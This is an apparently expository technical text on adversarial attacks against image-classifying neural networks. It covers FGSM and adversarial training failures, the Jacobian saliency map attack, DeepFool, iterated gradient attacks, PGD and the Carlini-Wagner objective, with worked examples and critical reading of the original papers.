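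Kurakin and colleagues also found that training on FGSM samples can make testing on them meaningless. A network trained this way classified 76.6% of clean images correctly but 87.0% of FGSM samples at ε = 16. FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, so the network can learn to infer the label from the pattern FGSM adds. They called this label leaking, and it disappeared when they used attacks that did not use the true label. Label leaking also occurred in the 2014 MNIST network, but for only 79 of 10,000 labels at ε = 0.3, so it can't explain much of the fall in error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%.

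*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that a network can reach a low loss on FGSM samples without becoming robust to every perturbation within the budget. Instead, its loss can curve near the training images so that the gradient gives FGSM an ineffective direction. Suppose that lowering some pixel by 0.1 raises the loss from 0.01 to 0.02, while raising it by 0.1 first lowers the loss a little and then increases it to 3. Based on the gradient at the original image, FGSM lowers the pixel and reaches a loss of only 0.02. This network and a robust one can therefore do equally well on the training objective. This is a case of gradient masking, where a model's gradients do not lead to adversarial samples that still exist.

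Tramèr and colleagues found that an adversarially trained Inception v3 had learned to weaken one-step attacks made on it as well as to resist them. One-step samples made on an undefended Inception v4 gave the trained network an error rate of 36.3%, while samples made on the trained network itself gave only 26.6%. The network gets roughly 22% of clean images wrong, so the transferred attack added about 14 percentage points and the white-box attack about 4. If the network were truly robust, an attacker who could see its weights would do at least as well as one who couldn't. The samples made on the trained network were also weak against other networks. They fooled an undefended Inception v3 36.4% of the time, compared with 42% to 44% for samples made on two other undefended networks.

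The 2014 paper contains a faint sign of this. The adversarially trained maxout network misclassified 19.6% of the samples made on the original network, slightly more than the 17.9% it misclassified when the samples were made on the adversarially trained network itself.

Tramèr and colleagues proposed training on samples from other, fixed networks, which the network in training cannot weaken by bending its own loss. They also showed that an attacker can escape the bent region by taking a small random step before computing the gradient. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, put a random start into the training itself. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and tested them against projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterated attack that keeps the perturbation within the budget:

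| Samples used in training | Step size | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step from a random point | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step from a random point | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step from a random point | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven PGD steps | | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Wong and colleagues describe the one-step method with a random start as effective as PGD training, but their table shows a gap of about 4.6 points between the two under the same accelerated training procedure. The one-step run took 12 minutes and the PGD run took 69. The fix is also fragile, since too large a step brings the accuracy back to zero (fourth row).

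They named this failure catastrophic overfitting, and it happens abruptly. In a CIFAR-10 example from *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy under PGD collapsed around the 13th pass through the training data, while accuracy on FGSM samples jumped. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) describes a sudden increase in the non-linearity of the loss when catastrophic overfitting occurs, which makes the FGSM step ineffective.

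A random start may only postpone the collapse. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), a Swin Transformer, a newer type of image network, trained well with randomly started FGSM for about 43 passes over the training data and then failed. By the 57th pass, it classified 52% of FGSM samples correctly but only 9.78% of samples from a 100-step PGD attack. According to *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024), a variant called N-FGSM avoids this failure at larger perturbation budgets without extra computation, but defending against stronger attacks still requires an explicit penalty, often one that keeps the loss close to linear around each training image.

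### How linear are these networks?

Goodfellow and colleagues offer the success of a crude linear attack as the main evidence for their explanation. They also traced a maxout network's scores for one digit as they varied ε along the FGSM direction. The scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial samples lie in rare pockets. On this view, the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches. Any perturbation that is large enough and points partly along the gradient should fool the model, and it should often fool other models that have learned similar weights.

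The RBF network's results also support the explanation. It misclassified 55.4% of the FGSM samples, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. An RBF network's units respond only near particular points, so its confidence falls when an input moves away from them, whereas a linear model's confidence often rises. The same contrast appeared on images of pure Gaussian noise, where a maxout network assigned some digit a probability above 0.5 for 98.35% of the images and the RBF network did so for none.

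Goodfellow and colleagues also rejected the idea that adversarial samples exploit quirks of individual networks that would disappear if several networks were averaged. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks misclassified 91.1% of the samples designed to fool the whole ensemble and 87.9% of those designed to fool just one member.

Measurements on larger networks are less favourable to the linear explanation. Tramèr and colleagues compared the one-step perturbation for an ordinary Inception v3 with the one that an iterated attack found. If the network were linear over the whole budget of 16/256, the two would have a cosine similarity close to 1, but the average was 0.13, and 0.02 for the adversarially trained version. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues found effective perturbations on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that pointed against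 the gradient at the original image, and the match with the gradient weakened as the perturbations grew. Near-linearity is therefore enough to produce adversarial samples, but many lie in directions that a linear approximation at the original image would not suggest.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers deliberately make networks behave linearly because this makes them easier to train. One of their examples is the ReLU unit, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so its graph is two straight lines. Another is the LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory cell that carries information across many steps. They also include sigmoid networks, because practitioners tune them to stay in the middle of the sigmoid curve, where it is nearly straight. If this linearity makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, recurrent networks should be about as vulnerable as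 feed-forward ones.

Goodfellow and colleagues did not test an LSTM, so for recurrent networks the linearity explanation is an inference from design. It is also hard to refute, because any differentiable function is nearly linear over a short enough distance, and they did not specify that distance in advance. An experiment in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* goes against the simplest version of the explanation, which implies that less linear units should help. Replacing ReLU with tanh, a curved function, lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained ImageNet networks on one-step samples by about 10 to 20 percentage points. The result may not apply to networks without adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried to build more non-linear networks, including deep RBF networks, but every version that resisted the attack had a high error rate on its training data.

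### A Boltzmann machine with recurrent connections

The 2014 paper includes one test on a model with recurrent connections, although Goodfellow and colleagues ran it to find out whether a generative model, which learns what the inputs look like as well as their labels, would resist adversarial samples. They chose the multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine because it was differentiable and classified well without a separate classifier on top. It misclassified 0.88% of clean MNIST digits and 97.5% of FGSM samples with ε = 0.25, compared with 89.4% for the ordinary maxout network on FGSM samples.

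A deep Boltzmann machine has layers of variables, like a feed-forward network, but adjacent layers influence each other in both directions, so it can't compute a label in one pass. It starts with rough estimates of the unknown variables, including the label, and repeatedly updates each layer from its neighbours until the estimates settle. Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-Prediction Deep Boltzmann Machines*, note that each update uses the result of an earlier one, so the whole procedure is a recurrent network. They run it for a preset number of iterations, between 5 and 15 in training, and backpropagate through all of them. Continuing the backpropagation to the pixels gives the input gradient that FGSM needs.

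The result is early evidence that FGSM works on models with feedback connections. However, running the model for a fixed number of iterations unfolds the loop into an acyclic computation, and the gradient comes from that computation. The attack therefore needs a model that can be unfolded this way.

The Boltzmann machine is also an easier case than a network that reads text, because it receives the complete image at every iteration and the image always has the same number of pixels. An LSTM receives a different word at each step, and its inputs vary in length. In their 2016 paper on recurrent networks, Papernot and colleagues cite the Boltzmann machine as a precedent and conclude that FGSM applies to recurrent networks as long as the loss is differentiable and the inputs are continuous-valued. Words do not meet the second condition, although pixels come close enough.

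## The Jacobian saliency map attack of 2015

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, which appeared online in November 2015, Papernot and colleagues introduced the Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA), a targeted attack. It changes a few pixels as much as possible, whereas FGSM changes every pixel by a small amount. JSMA chooses which pixels to change using the derivatives of every network output with respect to every input component.

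### What the attacker wants and knows

Papernot and colleagues classify attackers by their goals and their knowledge. They list four goals, from easiest to hardest:

- **Confidence reduction:** make the network less sure of its answer.
- **Misclassification:** make the network give any wrong class.
- **Targeted misclassification:** produce some input that the network puts in a chosen class, without starting from a particular image. An example is a pattern of noise that a network labels as a television.
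- **Source/target misclassification:** take a particular input and make the network put it in a chosen class.

Most later papers, and the other sections here, use "targeted" for the last of these.

Papernot and colleagues place the L-BFGS attack and FGSM at the top of the five-level knowledge scale described in the first section. At that level, the attacker has the network, the training data and the training loss. JSMA is one level down, because it needs only the architecture and weights. The difference is slight in practice, because L-BFGS and FGSM don't use the training images either, and an attacker who has the network can assume that its loss was cross-entropy.

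### Derivatives of the outputs

The loss is a single number, so its gradient has one entry per pixel. JSMA uses the Jacobian, which Papernot and colleagues call the forward derivative. For a network with M input components and N outputs F₁, …, F_N, it is the M × N table of derivatives:

∂F_j/∂x_i

Each entry in the Jacobian gives the rate at which one output changes as one input component increases. An MNIST classifier has 784 inputs and 10 outputs, so its Jacobian has 7,840 entries. The attacker can see which class outputs would rise or fall if a given pixel became brighter, and can look for pixels that favour the chosen class over the others.

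The AND network from the first section has two inputs and one output, so its Jacobian has two entries. Its output rises from 0.11 to 0.95 as one input rises from 0.37 to 0.43, an average slope of 14. Papernot and colleagues plotted the derivative over the whole input square and found a sharp ridge where the output switches from 0 to 1. The derivative is small where either input is close to 0. An attacker should therefore start near the ridge, at a point such as (1, 0.4), rather than at a point such as (1, 0).

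This example is weak evidence of a flaw in neural networks. The training data consisted of the four combinations of 0 and 1, so it apparently did not determine where between 0 and 1 the network's output should switch. The output at 0.43 is an error only because Papernot and colleagues decided that inputs should be rounded.

They describe methods based on the forward derivative as "much more powerful" than earlier gradient techniques. However, an attacker can also aim at a chosen class with the loss, as the L-BFGS attack and targeted FGSM do. The two approaches even use the same derivatives. Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, write out the gradient of the log-probability of a target class t:

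∂log F_t/∂x_i = (1 − F_t) ∂Z_t/∂x_i − Σ_{k≠t} F_k ∂Z_k/∂x_i

Here Z_k is the logit of class k and F_k is its probability. Targeted FGSM follows the sign of this expression, which adds up the Jacobian entries for all classes with weights set by the current probabilities. An attacker who has the separate entries can combine them by a different rule, and JSMA's rule is designed to pick out a few very effective pixels.

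### The chain rule, layer by layer

Let H₀ be the input x and H_k the list of outputs of layer k. Unit p of layer k multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights W_{k,p}, adds a constant b_{k,p} and applies an activation function f. By the chain rule, its derivative with respect to input component x_i is:

∂H_{k,p}/∂x_i = f′(W_{k,p}·H_{k−1} + b_{k,p}) × (W_{k,p}·∂H_{k−1}/∂x_i)

The only unknown on the right is the derivative of the previous layer. At the input, ∂H₀/∂x_i is 1 for component i and 0 for all the others, so the attacker starts there and applies the formula layer by layer until reaching the outputs.

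For example, take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and three classes:

- h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- Z_A = 2h₂, Z_B = 4h₁ − h₂ and Z_C = −2h₁

At x = (0.5, 0.6), the hidden units output 0.4 and 1.1. Both are positive, so f′ is 1 for each. The derivatives of h₁ with respect to the two inputs are 2 and −1, and those of h₂ are 1 and 1. One more application of the rule gives the Jacobian of the logits:

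| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit at x | 2.2 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| Derivative with respect to x₁ | 2 | 7 | −4 |
| Derivative with respect to x₂ | 2 | −5 | 2 |

The network's label is A. For instance, the 7 in the middle comes from 4 × 2 − 1 × 1.

Papernot and colleagues carry the derivatives forward from the input, whereas backpropagation carries them backward from the loss. The direction affects only the amount of computation. One backward pass gives the derivatives of one output with respect to every input, so ten backward passes, one for each digit class, would produce the same Jacobian for an MNIST classifier.

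### The saliency map

The saliency map gives each input component a score for how useful it would be to increase it. If the target class is t, the component needs to meet two conditions:

- Increasing it must not lower the target's output: ∂F_t/∂x_i ≥ 0.
- Increasing it must not raise the other outputs in total: Σ_{j≠t} ∂F_j/∂x_i ≤ 0.

A component that fails either condition scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the product of the two quantities, ignoring the minus sign:

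S(x, t)[i] = ∂F_t/∂x_i × |Σ_{j≠t} ∂F_j/∂x_i|

In the three-class example, suppose the attacker wants the network to choose class B. Increasing x₁ raises B's logit at a rate of 7 and changes the total of the other two at a rate of 2 − 4 = −2, so x₁ scores 7 × |−2| = 14. Increasing x₂ lowers B's logit and raises the others, so x₂ scores 0. The attacker therefore sets x₁ to its maximum of 1. The logits become 3.2 for A, 4.0 for B and −2.8 for C, so changing one component is enough to change the label to B.

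To find components to *decrease*, the attacker reverses both conditions. On the resulting map, x₂ scores 5 × 4 = 20, and setting x₂ to 0 would also change the label to B.

On real images, very few pixels meet both conditions on their own. Papernot and colleagues therefore score pairs, adding the two pixels' derivatives before they check the conditions. They illustrate this with two pixels:

| | Derivative of target class | Sum of derivatives of other classes | Result |
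|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel p₁ | 5 | 0.1 | fails, because the other classes rise |
| Pixel p₂ | −0.5 | −6 | fails, because the target falls |
| Both together | 4.5 | −5.9 | passes, with a score of 26.55 |

Each pixel in the pair has one large useful effect and one small harmful effect, which the other pixel more than offsets. Larger groups could work better still, but the number of combinations to check would grow quickly.

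### The loop

The attacker chooses a target class, the change θ to make to each selected pixel, and the maximum percentage of pixels to alter, Υ. The attack then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Find the pair of pixels with the highest score.
3. Change both by θ.
4. Remove from the search any pixel that has reached 0 or 1.
5. Run the network on the new image.

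The attack stops when the network outputs the target class, when no pixels are left to search, or after a maximum number of iterations. Each iteration alters two pixels, so for a 784-pixel image the maximum is 784 × Υ/200, rounded down, where Υ is the percentage of pixels the attack may alter. In the main experiment Υ was 14.5%, which allows 56 iterations, or 112 pixels.

Papernot and colleagues set θ to +1, so the attack raises every selected pixel to full intensity and then removes it from the search. With smaller values, the attack altered more pixels. It recomputes the Jacobian at every iteration, so each selection takes earlier changes to the image into account. But the search is greedy and never undoes a choice, so the attack may alter more pixels than necessary.

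### Logits or probabilities

The saliency map is defined using the network's outputs F, which for a classifier are probabilities, but Papernot and colleagues computed the derivatives of the logits. They explain that softmax makes the derivatives vary extremely, which makes the saliency map less accurate. On their sample digits, the network gave the correct class a probability of about 0.99 and most other classes less than one in a million. The derivative of a probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), so for those classes it is also below one in a million.

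Using logits also gives the two conditions separate roles. Logits have no fixed total, so a pixel can raise all of them at once. Probabilities always add up to 1, so any increase in the target's probability lowers the combined probability of the other classes by the same amount. If the attack used probabilities, each condition would imply the other, and the score would be the square of the target's derivative.

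The drawback of using logits is that a change in any logit counts equally, even if it doesn't affect the label. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 but also raises the least likely class by 15. JSMA would reject this pixel, even though the least likely class would remain very unlikely. They tested the logit and probability versions with no limit on the number of changes and found neither consistently better. With randomly chosen target classes, the logit version changed an average of 56 pixels on MNIST and the probability version 45. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 58 and 110.

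Combey and colleagues keep the logits but multiply each non-target class's derivative by that class's probability, as in the gradient of the log-probability above. This raised the success rate from 87.3% to 97.0% on MNIST test images and from 84.9% to 95.0% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, it also lowered the average number of pixels changed from 44.6 to 38.1. Another version, which also favours pixels with more room to increase, succeeded 98.7% of the time on MNIST and 97.0% on CIFAR-10.

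Weighting doesn't always help. In the three-class example, classes A and C have probabilities of 0.81 and 0.04, so the weighted sum for x₁ is 0.81 × 2 − 0.04 × 4 = 1.46. Because this is positive, the weighted map would reject the change that worked. Both maps are rules of thumb and don't guarantee the smallest set of changes.

### Results on MNIST

Papernot and colleagues attacked a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits. They first took one image of each digit and, with no limit on the number of changes, made the network misclassify it as each of the nine other digits. Each of the 90 resulting samples had between 2 and 108 changed pixels, or 0.26% to 13.78% of the image.

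The main experiment used 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets, and tried to make the network assign each image to each of the nine wrong classes. Of these 270,000 attempts, 97.10% succeeded. Successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784. Including the failures, which ran up to the limit, the average was 4.44%. The success rate was 97.05% on both training and test images, so having trained on an image did not help the network resist the attack.

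Lowering pixel intensities (θ = −1) worked less well, succeeding in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts. The successful attempts changed 3.62% of pixels on average. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing pixels leaves less information for the network to use. A simpler explanation is that most of an MNIST image is background already at 0, so this version of the attack has far fewer pixels it can change.

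The 97% figure depends on the network. These are the results of several tests on MNIST:

| Test | Limit on pixels changed | Success rate | Average pixels changed in successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues, increasing | 14.5% | 97.10% | 32 |
| Papernot and colleagues, decreasing | not stated | 64.7% | 28 |
| Combey and colleagues, main network | 14.5% | 87.34% | 44.6 |
| Carlini and Wagner, logit version | none | 100% | 56 |

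Combey and colleagues also used a LeNet, but trained it to 99.98% accuracy on the training images, versus 98.93% for the original. When they trained a second network to 99.34%, the success rate rose to 96.7%, close to the 2015 result. They conclude that the two studies do not contradict each other. Even so, the success rate under a fixed limit can differ by about 10 percentage points between two networks of the same design that both classify digits almost perfectly.

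Some digits were much harder to attack than others. It was difficult to get images classified as 1s or 7s, and easy to get them classified as 0s, 8s or 9s. Images that started as a 0, 2 or 8 were also harder to attack than those that started as a 1, 7 or 9. Much of this pattern makes sense for an attack that can only add ink, because a 1 has few strokes and an 8 has many. The difficulty of a class may therefore depend on whether the attack adds or removes ink, as well as on the network.

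Papernot and colleagues measure the hardness of a pair of classes by plotting the average share of pixels changed against the success rate, for nine limits on how many pixels may change, and taking the area under the curve. Because this requires thousands of attacks, they also propose a predictor that needs far less computation, the adversarial distance, which is the share of entries in the first saliency map that are zero. If few pixels can help the attacker at the outset, the image is probably hard to attack. Averaged over each pair of classes, the adversarial distance looked similar to the measured hardness, but they give no figure for how closely the two agree. A high adversarial distance also does not guarantee that an image is safe, since the map changes after every step.

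They then retrained the network with 18,000 adversarial samples added to its training data. The attack's success rate fell by 7.2%, and the average share of pixels it changed rose by 37.5%. When Combey and colleagues added 20,000 JSMA samples, the attack's success rate similarly fell from 87.3% to 77.9%. However, these tests used only saliency-map attacks, and training on FGSM samples had left networks vulnerable to stronger attacks.

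### Readable, but not imperceptible

Papernot and colleagues showed original and altered digits to 349 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They asked whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one.

| Images | Recognised as a digit | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Up to 14.29% of pixels changed | 95% | 90% |
| More than 14.29% changed | not stated | 71% |

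Papernot and colleagues infer from this a threshold of 14.29%, below which people read altered digits almost as well as the originals. But the study does not show that legibility drops at that point, because they sorted the images into five groups and the last group ran from 14.29% to 100%. The drop to 71% could have occurred anywhere in that range. The boundary also equals 112 of 784 pixels, the most that the attack could change in the main experiment. The study does show that people could still read most samples made within the attack's limit.

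A further test varied the size of the change to each pixel. For changes between −0.7 and +0.7, people classified the digits about as well as they did the originals. At the maximum change, −1 or +1, their accuracy fell to about 90%.

Papernot and colleagues also claim that humans "cannot perceive" the perturbation. They never asked participants whether an image looked altered, so their study provides no evidence for this. On a dark background, 32 pixels at full intensity are easy to see, and they describe the changes as speckles. They also found that the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher in adversarial samples than in ordinary digits, so a simple check could detect them. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack changed only 16 pixels on average on MNIST, and they still call the results visually noticeable.

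Whether JSMA's perturbations are small depends on the norm. Setting 32 black pixels to white gives an L0 norm of 32, compared with up to 784 for FGSM. But the L-infinity norm is 1, the largest possible, and the root-mean-square change is 0.20, about three times what Szegedy and colleagues needed to fool their sigmoid networks. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) points out that researchers more often limit the L2 or L-infinity norm when they want changes that people can't see.

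A few large changes make more sense than many small ones for other kinds of data. Papernot and colleagues mention malware, where an attacker can't slightly adjust every byte of a program and expect it to keep working. Likewise, an attacker can replace a few words in a text but can't change every word by a small amount.

Papernot and colleagues also ran the attack on a completely black image. When the target class was 0, 2, 3 or 5, the added pixels formed a recognisable digit, which they took as a sign that saliency maps find the features that matter for each class. But when Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their stronger attack, none of the results were recognisable. A network can evidently label an image as a digit when the image shows far less of that digit than a person would need to recognise it, and the recognisable shapes may have appeared partly because JSMA changed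 more pixels than necessary.

### The cost of searching pairs

JSMA took less than a second per MNIST sample on the original GPU setup. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes it as generally slower than FGSM because it has to compute the Jacobian, but Papernot and colleagues found that building the saliency map from the Jacobian took the most computation. The map uses only the target's derivatives and the sum of the other classes' derivatives, which two backward passes can supply without computing every Jacobian entry separately.

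The search over pairs is a bigger problem, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs. An MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels. A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 components and about 36 billion pairs, which the attack must search again at every iteration, so Carlini and Wagner could not run JSMA on ImageNet. They tried dropping the pair search, but success fell sharply, and they recorded a success rate of 0%. This figure reflects the amount of computation the attack needs and is not evidence that the ImageNet network was robust. Papernot and colleagues had expected their method to work on larger architectures, but the size of the input was the obstacle.

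The obstacle should apply only to the logit version. When the attack uses probabilities, the score of a pair is the square of the two pixels' combined effect on the target, so the best pair is the two pixels with the largest target derivatives, which the attacker can find without comparing pairs. Carlini and Wagner nevertheless recorded a 0% success rate for both versions.

Later L0 attacks avoid the pair search. *PDPGD* (2021) describes one that uses an evolutionary search to find a single pixel to change, and another that takes ordinary gradient steps and then reduces the perturbation to a fixed number of pixels.

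### Samples on a second model

Papernot and colleagues did not test whether their samples fooled any other network. JSMA stops changing an input as soon as the source network assigns it the target class, so its samples should transfer weakly, like those of the L-BFGS attack.

Combey and colleagues anticipated this problem when they used an untargeted version of JSMA against a traffic-sign classifier. They trained a substitute by querying the target, then made samples on the substitute, changing input components until they reached a fixed share, even if the substitute's label had already changed. With 1% of components changed, the samples fooled the substitute 65.9% of the time and the target 43%. With 5% changed, the rates were 96% and 71.9%. So sparse perturbations can transfer too, and larger ones transfer better, as with the L-BFGS samples. Both models were feed-forward networks trained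 for the same task, so the result does not show whether the samples transfer to recurrent networks.

### The two assumptions

Papernot and colleagues make only two assumptions about the architecture: the neurons form an acyclic network, and each neuron has a differentiable activation function.

The attack requires differentiable activation functions because the chain rule uses the derivative f′ at every unit. "The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" notes that this excludes few networks, since backpropagation has the same requirement. Strictly, the requirement rules out ReLU, which has no derivative at exactly 0. In practice, software assigns a value there, and Carlini and Wagner ran JSMA successfully on ReLU networks.

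The acyclic assumption is more restrictive. The attacker calculates the derivative one layer at a time, and each layer's derivative must depend only on layers already calculated. If the attacker treats a recurrent layer as a single layer, its derivative appears on both sides of the equation, so this method cannot compute it. Papernot and colleagues therefore left recurrent networks to future work, saying that the forward derivative "must be adapted to accommodate such networks". In 2016 they adapted it by unfolding the network.

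Calculating the Jacobian is the only step that requires an acyclic network. The saliency map is computed from the Jacobian, and the loop that changes the input uses only the map and the label the network assigns. If an attacker can differentiate a recurrent network's outputs with respect to its inputs, the rest of the attack can stay the same, as long as the inputs are numbers that can be raised or lowered freely.

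## DeepFool, iterated gradient steps and the Carlini-Wagner attack

Three attacks from 2015 and 2016 corrected weaknesses in L-BFGS and FGSM. DeepFool steps towards the nearest decision boundary, so it avoids the slow search of L-BFGS and finds much smaller perturbations than FGSM. The basic iterative method replaces FGSM's single large gradient step with many small ones. The Carlini-Wagner attack solves the same problem as L-BFGS but with a better objective. Like FGSM, all three need a differentiable model and continuous inputs.

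### DeepFool and the nearest boundary

For a linear classifier with score f(x) = w·x + b, the label changes where the score reaches 0. The score changes fastest along w, so the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is r = tw for some number t. Adding it changes the score by t‖w‖², and setting f(x) + t‖w‖² = 0 gives:

r = −f(x)w/‖w‖²

The two-input example from the first section had w = (3, −2) and a score of 0.3. Since ‖w‖² = 13, r = −(0.3/13) × (3, −2) = (−0.069, 0.046). The length of r is 0.083, which is the distance to the boundary given in that section.

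A deep network's score is curved, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximate it near the current point by a linear function with the same value and gradient. They apply the formula to that function, move to the new point and repeat until the label changes. For example, suppose the score is f(x) = x₁² + x₂ − 1 and the input is (1, 1):

| Step | Point | Score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 1 | (2, 1) |
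| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.16 | (1.2, 1) |
| 2 | (0.521, 0.734) | 0.006 | (1.04, 1) |
| 3 | (0.518, 0.731) | 0.00001 | |

The total perturbation is 0.552 long. The nearest point on the boundary is 0.538 away, in a slightly different direction, so DeepFool's perturbation is about 3% too long. The method is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. The steps can also approach the boundary without crossing it, as in this example, which is why Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02.

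With many classes, DeepFool compares them all at every step, so it doesn't need a separate run for each wrong class as L-BFGS does. It estimates the distance to the boundary between the original class and each wrong class by dividing the gap between their scores by the length of the difference between the scores' gradients. It then steps towards the nearest boundary.

In the three-class network from the previous section, the label was A. Class B trailed by 1.7 with a gradient difference of (5, −7), so its boundary was 1.7/√74 = 0.20 away. Class C trailed by 3.0 with a gradient difference of (−6, 0), so its boundary was 0.5 away. DeepFool therefore chooses B and changes the input by (0.115, −0.161). JSMA changed only one component but had to move it by 0.5.

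Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the average length of the perturbation as a fraction of the length of the image:

| Network | DeepFool | L-BFGS | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0027 | not measured | 0.035 |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0019 | not measured | 0.047 |

DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FGSM, because the DeepFool paper used the same ε for every image, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of images, when many would have needed less. The L2 norm also favours DeepFool, but a version of DeepFool for the L-infinity norm still needed only a third to a half of FGSM's ε on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

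Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also trained the networks for five more passes on altered images. With DeepFool samples, the average perturbation needed to fool the MNIST networks grew by 50%, and LeNet's test error on clean digits fell from 1% to 0.8%. With FGSM samples, the error rose to 4.4%, and some networks became easier to fool. They think the FGSM perturbations were so large that they could change one digit into another. Training on DeepFool samples also became less effective when the perturbations were doubled or tripled, which supports this explanation. However, they measured robustness with DeepFool itself, so the gain may not extend to other attacks.

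### Why several small steps beat one large step

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept FGSM's fixed budget but recomputed the gradient as the image changed. Their basic iterative method starts from the original image x₀ = x and repeats:

xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ + α sign(∇J(xₙ)))

If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value or left the range 0–255, clipping sets it to the nearest allowed value. They set α to 1 intensity level and used the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, so an ε of 16 gives 20 steps. This is enough for a pixel to change by the full ε without the attack requiring too much computation.

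Small steps help because the best direction for one pixel can depend on how far the others have moved. Suppose that an attacker may change two pixels by u and v levels, each up to 4 in either direction, and that the loss is:

J = 0.5 + 0.025u + 0.01v − 0.0125uv

At the original image, both derivatives are positive, so FGSM raises both pixels by 4. But once u is above 0.8, raising v lowers the loss. The basic iterative method notices this after its first step and reverses v:

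| Attack | Changes (u, v) in order | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | (4, 4) | 0.44 |
| Basic iterative method | (1, 1), (2, 0), (3, −1), (4, −2), (4, −3) | 0.72 |

With two classes, the predicted label flips when the loss exceeds 0.69. The five small steps flip the label, but the single large step raises the classifier's confidence in the right answer.

Kurakin and colleagues also tried a targeted version, which steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, because untargeted errors on ImageNet can be trivial, such as confusing two breeds of sled dog. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, four ImageNet networks misclassified 99% to 100% of the samples that this version generated against them with ε = 16, compared with 73% to 79% for the untargeted version. Adversarial samples within the budget therefore existed for nearly every image, but the untargeted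 attack missed many of them because its loss led it in a poor direction, which taking more steps does not correct.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues pointed out that the iterated method is essentially projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard technique for optimising within constraints. Projection moves a point that has left the allowed region to the closest point inside it, which for an L-infinity budget is the same as clipping. They started each run from a random point within the budget, so repeated runs give the attacker several chances per image.

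To see whether the starting point mattered, Madry et al. ran PGD from 100,000 random points for each of five images. The runs ended at very different perturbations but with similar losses. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients won't find much better perturbations than PGD does, and that a network trained to resist PGD would therefore resist all such attacks. The evidence comes from MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and they acknowledge that repeated runs of one method can all miss the same isolated maximum of the loss.

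### The Carlini-Wagner objective

Carlini and Wagner went back to looking for the smallest targeted perturbation. Their L2 attack minimises:

‖δ‖² + c × g(x + δ)

where g(x′) = max(max_{i≠t} Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ)

Z_i is the logit of class i, t is the target class and κ is a confidence setting. With κ = 0, g is the amount by which the target's logit falls below the highest logit, and it is 0 when the target's logit is the highest. While g is 0, the attack minimizes only the size of the perturbation. In the three-class example, g is 2.2 − 0.5 = 1.7 for target B at the original input.

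With a higher κ, the attack continues until the target leads every other class by κ. For κ = 1 in this example, the shortest perturbation has length 2.7/√74 = 0.31, compared with 0.20 for κ = 0.

Carlini and Wagner chose this margin after testing seven objectives. With random targets on MNIST, cross-entropy always succeeded but produced perturbations about 25% longer than the margin did. The same margin computed from probabilities instead of logits succeeded only 44% of the time. They explain that probabilities hardly change near the original image but change abruptly near the boundary. The attack therefore needs a huge c to move away from the original image, and with c that large, the penalty on the perturbation's size has almost no effect. This explanation fits cross-entropy less well, because the logarithm keeps the gradient large even when the target is very unlikely.

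Pixels must also stay between 0 and 1. Clipping after every step interferes with optimisers that remember earlier steps, so Carlini and Wagner optimise a new variable w for each pixel and set:

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so every w gives a valid pixel. Setting w to −2, 0 and 2 gives 0.018, 0.5 and 0.982. Carlini and Wagner then run Adam, a common optimiser, for up to 10,000 steps at each of 20 values of c, looking for the smallest c for which the attack succeeds.

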